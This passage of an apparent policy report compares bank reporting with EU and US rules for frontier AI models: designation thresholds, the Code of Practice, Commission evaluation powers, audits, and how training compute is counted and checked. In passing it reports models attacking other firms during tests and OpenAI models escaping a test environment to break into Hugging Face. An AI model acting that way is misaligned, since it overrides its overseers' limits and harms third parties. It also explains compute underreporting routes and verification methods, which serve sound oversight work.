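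Countries need to agree on the method as well. If American banks reported daily averages and European banks reported quarter-end averages, the Committee would be adding figures measured in different ways in the denominator. Any December dip would lower a European bank's average more than an American one's. According to the summary by the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), the trade associations wanted the Committee to set a minimum standard, and national authorities to wait until the Committee had finished its work before settling their approach to averaging.

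### The American proposal

In March 2026, seven months before the Committee's final amendments, the Federal Reserve proposed using annual averages for certain indicators that it now measures on one date. It said this would reduce banks' incentive to make temporary adjustments at year-end. It invited comments until 18 June 2026 and said it was withdrawing a proposal from 2023.

American banks may have more reason than others to reduce their indicators in December. Each American G-SIB must calculate its score by two methods and is subject to the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Method 1 closely resembles the Basel score. Method 2 replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed for short periods mainly from other financial firms. For the other categories, it multiplies the bank's figures by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by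 global denominators. A bank that cuts its derivatives therefore lowers its method 2 score even if every other bank does the same.

The wholesale funding measure already uses averages, but a bank can lower this part of its score by adding riskier assets. A G-SIB divides its average weighted funding by its average risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. A bank with $200 billion of weighted funding and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets scores 70 points. If its risk-weighted assets rise to $1,100 billion, the score drops to 64, even though its funding is unchanged and it has taken on more risk. The proposal would fix this by using the absolute amount of funding instead.

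The Federal Reserve also wants to make the surcharge change less between method 2 buckets. At present, a single point at the edge of a bucket can change the surcharge by half a percentage point, or €2.5 billion for the bank in the example. If the surcharge changed by 0.1 percentage points every 20 points, dropping down one bucket would lower that bank's surcharge by €0.5 billion. More banks would be close to an edge, but each would gain less from briefly lowering its score in December.

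## What must AI developers report, and who checks it?

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the banks' annual return. A developer notifies the European Commission when a model meets a condition. What the Commission learns after that depends on the developer's voluntary commitments and on what officials ask.

California and New York require large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, but neither state collects figures that an authority could add up or rank. Outside checks are even newer, and most are still only powers that haven't been used, duties that haven't taken effect, or promises.

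### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

A model qualifies for designation under Article 51 of the AI Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

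The definition is relative, like a bank's score, because it compares a model with the most advanced models, which keep improving. The threshold is fixed until the Commission changes it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. A developer that trains very efficiently could match the leading models with less compute than the threshold. According to the Commission's summary of Article 52, it would still have to notify the Commission. However, it would have no formula for determining when its model had matched the leading ones.

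The two-week deadline runs from the day the model meets the condition or the day it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second date is usually earlier, because developers plan large training runs in advance. Suppose a developer starts a 90-day run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March. At a steady pace, the model crosses the threshold on 30 March, and a deadline counted from that day would be 13 April. But the developer knew the size of the run when it started, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March.

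The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Article 52 does not prescribe a form, a list of items or a unit, so an estimate clearly above 10^25 FLOP could be enough.

A developer that wants an exception argues for it in the notification. It might show, for example, that an inefficient training run produced a model far less capable than the leading models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model counts as a systemic-risk model. Banks have no comparable right, since only supervisors can propose adjusting a bank's score.

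### Designation without a formula

The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. This panel of experts advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's rules for the panel require its experts to be independent of AI developers.

For these decisions the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

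| Criterion | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The number of adjustable values in the model |
| Training data | Its quality or size, for example in tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Training compute | FLOP, or an estimate based on cost, time or energy use |
| Inputs and outputs | Whether the model handles text, images, biological sequences or several types of data |
| Evaluation results | Performance on tests, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools |
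| Reach among businesses | The Act presumes a high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| End-users | The number of registered users |

The Annex gives no weights for these criteria, and only the criterion for business users includes a number. Two officials with the same data could therefore reach different conclusions, and an outsider could not recalculate the result the way an analyst can recalculate a bank's score. The open-ended list does let the Commission respond to a dangerous model that used little compute. The Commission can also change the criteria by delegated act.

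A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation under Annex XIII, but only after six months and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. An AI model that falls behind its competitors therefore keeps its status until someone acts, whereas the Basel Committee rescores every bank each year without being asked.

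Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's first public list of systemic-risk models and does not specify what the list must show besides the models. It is unclear whether the Commission had published one by early December 2026. If the list gave only names, readers would not know whether a model was included because of its compute, user numbers or test results.

### What the Code of Practice adds

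Once a model counts as a systemic-risk model, its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission received the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from independent experts in July 2025. The code sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties, and the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. Those that haven't must show in another way that they comply.

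Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for each systemic-risk model and give it to the AI Office by the time they release the model. In some cases they may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if they provide an interim one. The report covers:

- how the model works, how the developer trained it and how people are likely to use it
- which risks the developer identified, and how it tested for them
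- which safeguards it introduced, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable
- what outside evaluators found, if any took part

The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help officials judge whether a score means what the developer claims. A bank's workbook has no equivalent, because officials can understand a euro figure for Level 3 assets without seeing a sample of the assets.

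The Code requires a developer to update its report when it has reason to believe that its earlier conclusions no longer hold, for example after a serious incident. For their most capable models, signatories also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. This is the closest EU law comes to a periodic return for AI models. But the Code specifies the subjects a report must cover without setting units of measurement. Two developers can follow it while using different tests for the same risk, so the AI Office can't simply compare their results. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive details removed.

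Someone inside the company has to check the report before it reaches the AI Office. Under Commitment 8 of the Code, developers assign four responsibilities to named parts of the organisation: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Assurance means checking whether the other arrangements work, as an internal audit department does in a bank. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for this allocation because it was the area that most needed clarification. An internal auditor can catch errors early but is employed by the company that submits the report.

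### The Commission's first requests

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In May 2026 it still depended on developers to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced an agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

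The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission still describes informal compliance dialogues as its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where those dialogues fall short, but it soon used those powers. Under Article 91, it can request the documents that developers must keep and any further information it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines.

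The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is probably too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

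The Commission sent two sets of questions. One covered model safety and security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in compliance dialogues. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other firms during tests.

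It is less clear whether the recipients had to answer. Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model. But for general-purpose models, Mondaq describes the August requests as legally binding and lists ignoring one as a ground for a fine. A cautious developer would therefore treat the request as compulsory despite its title.

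Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers whose turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The same limit applies to fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which gives developers a strong reason to check their figures before sending them.

These requests resemble a bank examiner's questions more than a reporting template. The Commission can ask each company about whatever concerns it most and follow up. But it can turn the answers into comparable indicators only if it asks every developer the same questions, with the same definitions and reference date. Article 91 would let it send all developers of systemic-risk models an identical form without a new law, at least for information that helps it assess compliance.

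### How the Commission can test a model

A written answer is still the developer's own statement, but the AI Office can check it by evaluating the model under Article 92. According to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate the model only if the developer's information is insufficient to assess compliance or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

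An outside check is only useful if the evaluator can see the relevant evidence, is independent of the developer and has agreed criteria for judging what it finds. The European Commission has strong powers to obtain access. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can issue a decision requiring a developer to open its source code, its model weights (the values the model learned in training) and the infrastructure that runs the model. Evaluators can receive every level of access that the developer's employees have, and can inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it.

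The regulation also lets the Commission set minimum speeds, so that a slow connection doesn't prevent large-scale tests. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them, which would inflate later results. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

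The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with the developer or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would be hard to apply because many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Developers can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

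The system for checking AI models is weakest in its agreed criteria. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU recognises as a way to comply with its law, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated by its research service. Following the Code of Practice does not give a company the same presumption. An evaluator can therefore establish how a model behaves and still disagree with the developer about whether that behaviour is safe enough.

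The AI Office also has few people for this work. It has more than 140 staff, and over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds. The European Commission says it can also buy in outside expertise, and that one part of its call for tenders on AI safety covers testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

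The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Yet a developer may have to notify the Commission while it is still training the model, so it is unclear what the Commission can do about an accident after notification but before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act's pre-release rules made it unclear how it could be enforced in this case, according to a New York Times analysis relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

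In urgent cases, where there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it finishes an investigation. These can include keeping a model off the market. Bank supervisors have similar emergency powers but rarely need to use them over a wrong indicator. A developer's test results, however, may be the main evidence that an AI model is safe to release, so an error in them can matter immediately.

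### The American survey that never started

The United States nearly required AI developers to file periodic returns. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies that trained, or planned to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

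In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning this into a quarterly survey. Companies would have reported any relevant training run or cluster they had or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions about their training, the security and ownership of the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model cause harm. Companies would have had 30 days to answer.

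The proposal would also have required a company to report changes for the seven quarters after its first notification, or confirm that there were none. Like the "Confirmed zero" in the banks' workbook, this confirmation would have let the regulator distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that forgot to report. Companies would have given the information to the government in confidence, with no public version.

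President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Bureau never adopted the rule. The proposal still shows that regulators can design a quarterly return around training compute, but no company completed the survey in its final form, so it is unknown whether the answers would have been comparable.

### What California and New York require

States have since adopted laws that rely much more on publication. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, although developers have had to register since November 2026, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

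Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The 10,000 chips that could reach the EU threshold in under twelve days would need about 116 days to reach this one. A developer that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore have to notify the European Commission but would have no duties for it under either state law. The state laws' most demanding duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

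| | Federal survey (proposed in 2024, abandoned) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, or a very large computing cluster | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Content | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, test results | Safety framework, report on each new model, risk summaries, incidents | Registration, safety framework, report on each new model, incidents |
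| Recipient | Department of Commerce | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal risks | The public; Department of Financial Services for registration and incidents |
| Frequency | Quarterly | At each release; framework reviewed yearly; internal risks normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | At each release; incidents within 72 hours |
| Public | Nothing about individual companies | Frameworks and model reports | Frameworks and model reports |

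A framework under SB 53 describes how a large developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states to what extent, if any, outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use yet, a stage of development that largely falls outside the EU Act. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. These summaries resemble a periodic regulatory return, but the law sets no common measure of the risk from internal use.

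If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the Office will publish annual summaries that don't identify the companies, so the public will learn how many incidents happened but not which models were involved.

Neither state requires a developer to publish its training compute, even though compute determines whether the law applies. Publishing the required documents suggests that a company believes it has crossed 10^26 operations, but a company below the threshold could also publish them voluntarily. A company that wrongly decides it is below the threshold may not publish them at all. New York's registration could reduce this problem by giving officials a list of the companies that accept they are covered.

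New York placed its new office in the department that already supervises banks and insurers, so the office has colleagues with experience of periodic returns. California can fine developers up to $1 million for a violation. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the largest companies, these fines are small compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover.

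### The nearest thing to a common form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the only international reporting form for AI developers. The form grew out of the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023. The OECD launched it in February 2025 and published the first responses, from about 20 organisations, that April.

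All participants answer the same questions. The seven sections cover how they identify risks, secure their systems, inform users, govern themselves, label AI-generated content, invest in safety research and contribute to wider social goals. The answers are public, and the OECD encourages participants to update them every year. In these respects the form comes closer to the banks' disclosures than anything in the EU or American laws does.

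The form differs in that most questions ask participants to describe a practice, and it has no set of numerical indicators with common units. It also treats the organisation as a whole, so one answer may cover several models with very different abilities. A researcher can compare what two companies claim to do about cybersecurity, but can't use the form to decide which of their models poses more risk.

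The OECD does not audit the answers, and a company that declines to take part faces no penalty. The form could still save regulators some work. If regulators agreed on a few numerical items, such as a model's release date and the range its training compute falls into, they could add those items to the form companies already fill in.

### Who would audit AI developers?

An independent audit goes further than an evaluation, because the auditor gives a formal opinion on whether stated criteria have been met. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. As written, that requirement is stricter than the Basel disclosure rules, which do not require an external opinion on a bank's thirteen indicators.

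How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who reads only a company's policies can confirm only that they exist. To check whether staff follow them, the auditor needs access to internal records, test results and the people who ran the tests. The auditor may also be less independent if the developer chooses and pays them. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, but there professional licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and public oversight limit it.

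Choosing criteria may be the hardest problem for the first auditors. Without an accepted standard for safe AI development, they could check whether the developer kept the promises in its own framework. That is a reasonable start, but a company with modest promises could pass more easily than one with ambitious promises, and readers of the annual opinion would not see the difference unless the auditor also judged the framework.

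SB 813 is one of two California bills that address the supply of auditors. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over injury or damage could have used its model's certificate as a defence. The approved organisations would have set much of the standard themselves. This would have filled the gap in criteria, but it might have led them to compete for clients by being lenient. The attorney general's power to withdraw approval was meant to prevent this.

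The other bill, AB 1405, proposed a public registry in which AI auditors would enrol before carrying out audits required by state law. People could report auditor misconduct through the same system. A registry makes it easier to find out who audited whom and to exclude bad auditors, but it does not give auditors access to developers' systems or define a good result.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord may lead companies to hire auditors before any law requires it. But no regulator can enforce the accord, and two companies could both claim to have complied after giving their auditors very different tasks.

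Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On-site evaluators could learn far more than those who receive a finished model shortly before release. For instance, they could see failed tests and ask why the developer repeated them. But their independence is harder to secure, because the developer can withdraw its invitation.

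The Code of Practice generally requires signatories to involve independent external evaluators, but excuses them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission says the AI Office is working with experts on the qualifications and independence that evaluators need. Until the office finishes, developers have considerable freedom to decide who counts as independent.

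Audits can differ greatly in depth, so some researchers want auditors to state how much assurance they provide. Financial auditors already do this. To provide reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to give an opinion that the figures are right in all important respects. Limited assurance involves less work, and the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest a serious error.

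Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scale for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require deeper access to non-public information. A regulator could use such a scale to decide how thoroughly to check each figure. For example, it might accept a low level for a model so far above the compute threshold that a 20% error would not bring it below, and demand a higher level when a developer claims its model is just under the threshold.

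The scale indicates how deep an audit goes, but auditors would still need a definition of each figure they check. Banks' greatest advantage over AI developers is in how their figures are defined, as the following comparison shows.

| | Banks | AI models under EU law | AI developers in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exposures above €200 billion, G-SIB status in the previous year or a supervisor's decision | More than 10^25 FLOP, high-impact capabilities or a Commission decision | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million |
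| Unit reported on | Banking group | Model | Company for frameworks, model for release reports |
| Frequency | Annual; quarterly on the American form | One notification; Code signatories also report at release and provide updates | At each release and after incidents; California also expects regular summaries of internal risks |
| Definitions | Common template with 59 pages of instructions | Numerical threshold; the Code sets subjects but few common units | Required subjects, with methods chosen by the developer |
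| Checks | Automatic tests, internal sign-off and supervisors' review; no required audit of the indicators | Information requests, Commission evaluations and, under the Code, external evaluators | Penalties for violations; no audit requirement in California, whereas Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 |
| Publication | Thirteen indicators per bank, denominators, and a list with buckets | A list of models; summaries of Code reports in some cases | Frameworks and release reports; incident reports stay with the state |

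## Can regulators collect and check training compute?

Training compute is probably the AI figure that regulators have defined most carefully. Article 52 prescribes no unit or method for it, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply both. Under the guidelines, a developer's notification should include an estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the developer calculated it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

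Checking the estimate is harder. A supervisor can learn from ordinary business records how many chips a developer had and for how long. Researchers have proposed several ways to prove what the chips did, but have mostly tested them on small models, single chips or simulated data.

### Two ways to count

A developer can count the operations that its model's design requires, or work out how much its chips did. The Commission accepts either approach.

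For many language models, the design gives a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations.

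Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes to the Austrian regulator RTR.

The hardware formula needs no information about the model:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure that the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100:

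20,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the run uses several types of chip, the developer takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

### When an error matters

Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four inputs. The table shows how it affects the total for the 20,000-chip run and for a 3,000-chip run over the same 90 days.

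| Utilisation | 20,000 chips (FLOP) | 3,000 chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 6.9 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^25 |

The larger run passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at any utilisation above 6.5%, so the developer has to notify the Commission whichever row is right. The smaller run passes it at about 43%, and an error of a few percentage points can change whether the model counts as a systemic risk.

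The Commission permits an error of 30% of the reported estimate. A developer that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 10^25, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 could have used slightly less than 10^25. An estimate between these two values can meet the Commission's rule without showing which side of the 10^25 threshold the model is on. Rounding to two significant figures adds a smaller uncertainty, because a reported 1.0 × 10^25 could have been rounded from a value just below or just above the threshold.

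A 30% margin of error would be too large for scoring banks. If total exposures were wrong by that much, a size score of 300 would move by 90 points and the overall score by 18, enough to put many banks in the wrong bucket. The same error matters less with a single compute threshold, because it can only misclassify models near the threshold.

The exact figure can still matter for a model well above the threshold. If a developer argues that its model is an exception, the Commission considers how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, as one sign of whether the model is among the most advanced.

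### What the Commission counts

Developers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, through all later development by the same company, so compute spent on updates counts towards the total. If a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the original training and 1.5 × 10^24 on each of two updates, the second update takes the model over the threshold.

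Developers should make their first estimate before the large run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep tracking their actual and expected compute.

The total also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model produces. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But developers can leave out the compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible. This wording seems to let a developer generate its own data, publish it and subtract the compute.

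A developer that merges two models, or starts from the weights of an existing one, must add the compute used to train those weights. The rules are more lenient for distillation, in which a new model is trained on the outputs of an older one. Suppose the older model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the new training takes 4 × 10^24. A developer that starts from the old weights reports 1.2 × 10^25. One that distils the old model reports 4 × 10^24 plus the compute for generating any private training data, and may stay below the threshold with a model of similar ability.

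California's SB 53 has a much shorter definition. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, according to the text on CounselStack. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning (further training, often for a particular use), reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

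| | EU guidelines | SB 53 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 floating-point operations | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Later fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but falls under the general rule | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded examples | Not named |
| Merged or reused weights | Compute behind them counts | Not named, but may be a material modification |
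| Training of a distilled model's parent | Does not have to count | Not named |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Do not have to count | Not named |
| Permitted error | 30% | None stated |

California's mention of integer operations closes a small gap, because a literal reader of the AI Act might leave them out. Some chips can calculate with whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers.

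The EU guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. A company normally takes on the developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained on 20,000 chips, that limit is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that uses 10^25 FLOP to modify the 20,000-chip model could have full duties if the original developer keeps its compute figure secret, but none if the developer publishes it.

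### Where two honest developers could differ

Two developers could follow these rules in good faith and still report different totals for the same run. The Commission asks for the average utilisation of the chips but does not define it. One developer might enter the share of peak speed that its chips achieved, say 40%, which is the correct input for the formula. Another might enter the figure from its monitoring software, which is often the share of time that a chip was busy at all, say 95%. For the 20,000 chips, the first would report 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the second 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

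The peak speed depends on the number format, because chips perform more operations per second with shorter numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists a peak for Nvidia's older A100 of 312 trillion operations per second in common 16-bit formats and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trains in a shorter format but enters the speed for a longer one could therefore report half the true total.

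The architecture formula can be wrong by much more. The Commission limits it to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If such a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP when all parameters are counted and 6 × 10^24 when only the active ones are. The lower figure is close to the compute actually used.

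The formula also omits the computation that relates tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text that a model processes at once. The Commission allows this omission if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in that text. A model with a billion parameters would have to process 12 billion tokens at once to fail this test, so in practice every model passes, including those for which the omitted computation is considerable.

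Reinforcement learning causes the most important disagreement, because developers now use it heavily and the annex on counting doesn't mention it. Suppose a dense model with 200 billion parameters trains on 6 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The model then generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted answers, and the developer trains it on the best 2 trillion. The two rounds of training total 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Generating the answers takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so counting it adds 4 × 10^24 and raises the total to 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

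The rule on synthetic data suggests that the compute used to generate all the answers counts, even the discarded ones. But a developer could argue that attempts at a task are not synthetic data. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model, which scores the answers, but are unclear on whether the compute used to run it counts.

Developers can also choose whether to count recomputation. To save memory, they often delete intermediate results and calculate them again later. If they repeat the whole forward calculation, the work rises from six to eight operations per parameter and token. One developer could therefore report a third more compute than another for the same training, which is more than the permitted error.

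A reporting template could remove most of these differences. It would need separate lines for pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and data generation, with a definition of utilisation and an entry for the number format. Like the banks' workbook, it could require developers to confirm a zero on any line that does not apply.

### What ordinary records can prove

A developer that wants to avoid designation would underreport its compute. A supervisor therefore needs evidence that the report is complete, as well as evidence that the reported work took place.

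| Record | What it helps to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | How many chips the developer rented, and for how long | Do not cover chips that the developer owns, or what any chip did |
| Scheduler logs | Which job ran on which chips, and when | The developer keeps the logs and could leave jobs out |
| Chip inventory | The most that the developer's own chips could have computed | Does not cover rented chips or actual use |
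| Power records | Whether the chips were running at roughly the claimed level | The same energy can support very different amounts of computation |

These records are more useful when compared with each other. The 90-day run on 20,000 chips takes 43.2 million chip-hours. If the developer rents the chips, its invoices should cover at least that many chip-hours, and the cloud company can confirm them from its own accounts. At 700 watts per chip, the chips alone would use about 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the invoices show 60 million chip-hours, the supervisor can ask what the other 16.8 million were used for and check the answer against the scheduler logs.

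An inventory can rule out a large run. With 300 such chips, a developer could not reach 10^25 FLOP in a year even at full speed, unless it also rented chips. For larger developers, the inventory gives only a loose upper limit on compute. The 20,000 chips could have performed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at full speed, two and a half times the estimate.

Digital signatures could show a supervisor whether anyone altered such records after the developer signed them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that link a finished model to the type of chip, the start and end times and a checksum of the training logs. But a developer can sign a false log, so the signature does not replace an outside record such as an invoice.

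Compute accounting applies the same reasoning to a whole data centre. Under the scheme in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), special hardware would issue a receipt for each job. If the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity and none belongs to a large training run, there was no capacity left for a hidden one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests dividing chips into small groups, with connections between groups too slow for joint training. Compute accounting works only if the inspector knows about every data centre the developer uses.

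### Re-running parts of the training

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors monitor large training runs through the chips. The chips would log their activity, and inspectors would later re-run parts of the declared work to check whether the results matched. Much of the later research builds on this idea.

Inspectors can check short stretches of a training run more easily than the whole run. Repeating the whole run is expensive, and *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs with different random starting values produce different models that are both valid. If the developer commits in advance to a starting state and a sequence of data, an inspector can repeat a few steps and should get almost the same numbers. Small differences remain because chips do not always round in the same way. *OVIG* (2026) checks the changes that each step makes to the model while allowing for differences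 caused by the type of hardware.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a developer falsifies 300 steps and an inspector re-runs 1% of all steps at random, the chance of missing every false step is:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional replays with a compact fingerprint of the model at every step. They tested the method on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. In their 2.02-billion-parameter reference run, the method made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Some earlier methods based on cryptographic proofs needed nearly a second per step for a model with just 10 million parameters.

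Their main aim was to show which data a model had learned from, but a regulator could use the same record to count the training steps. A complete chain from the random starting values to the finished model would leave no gap for secret training. But it would not show the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the Commission also counts. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a protected program running on its own machines. Llama 3 405B has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the tests, so the overhead for a frontier model is unknown.

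### Measuring from outside the chips

Some researchers want to avoid trusting the developer's hardware at all. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied an electricity meter for a whole data centre. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. This makes power use rise and fall in a steady rhythm, which distinguishes training from answering users' questions.

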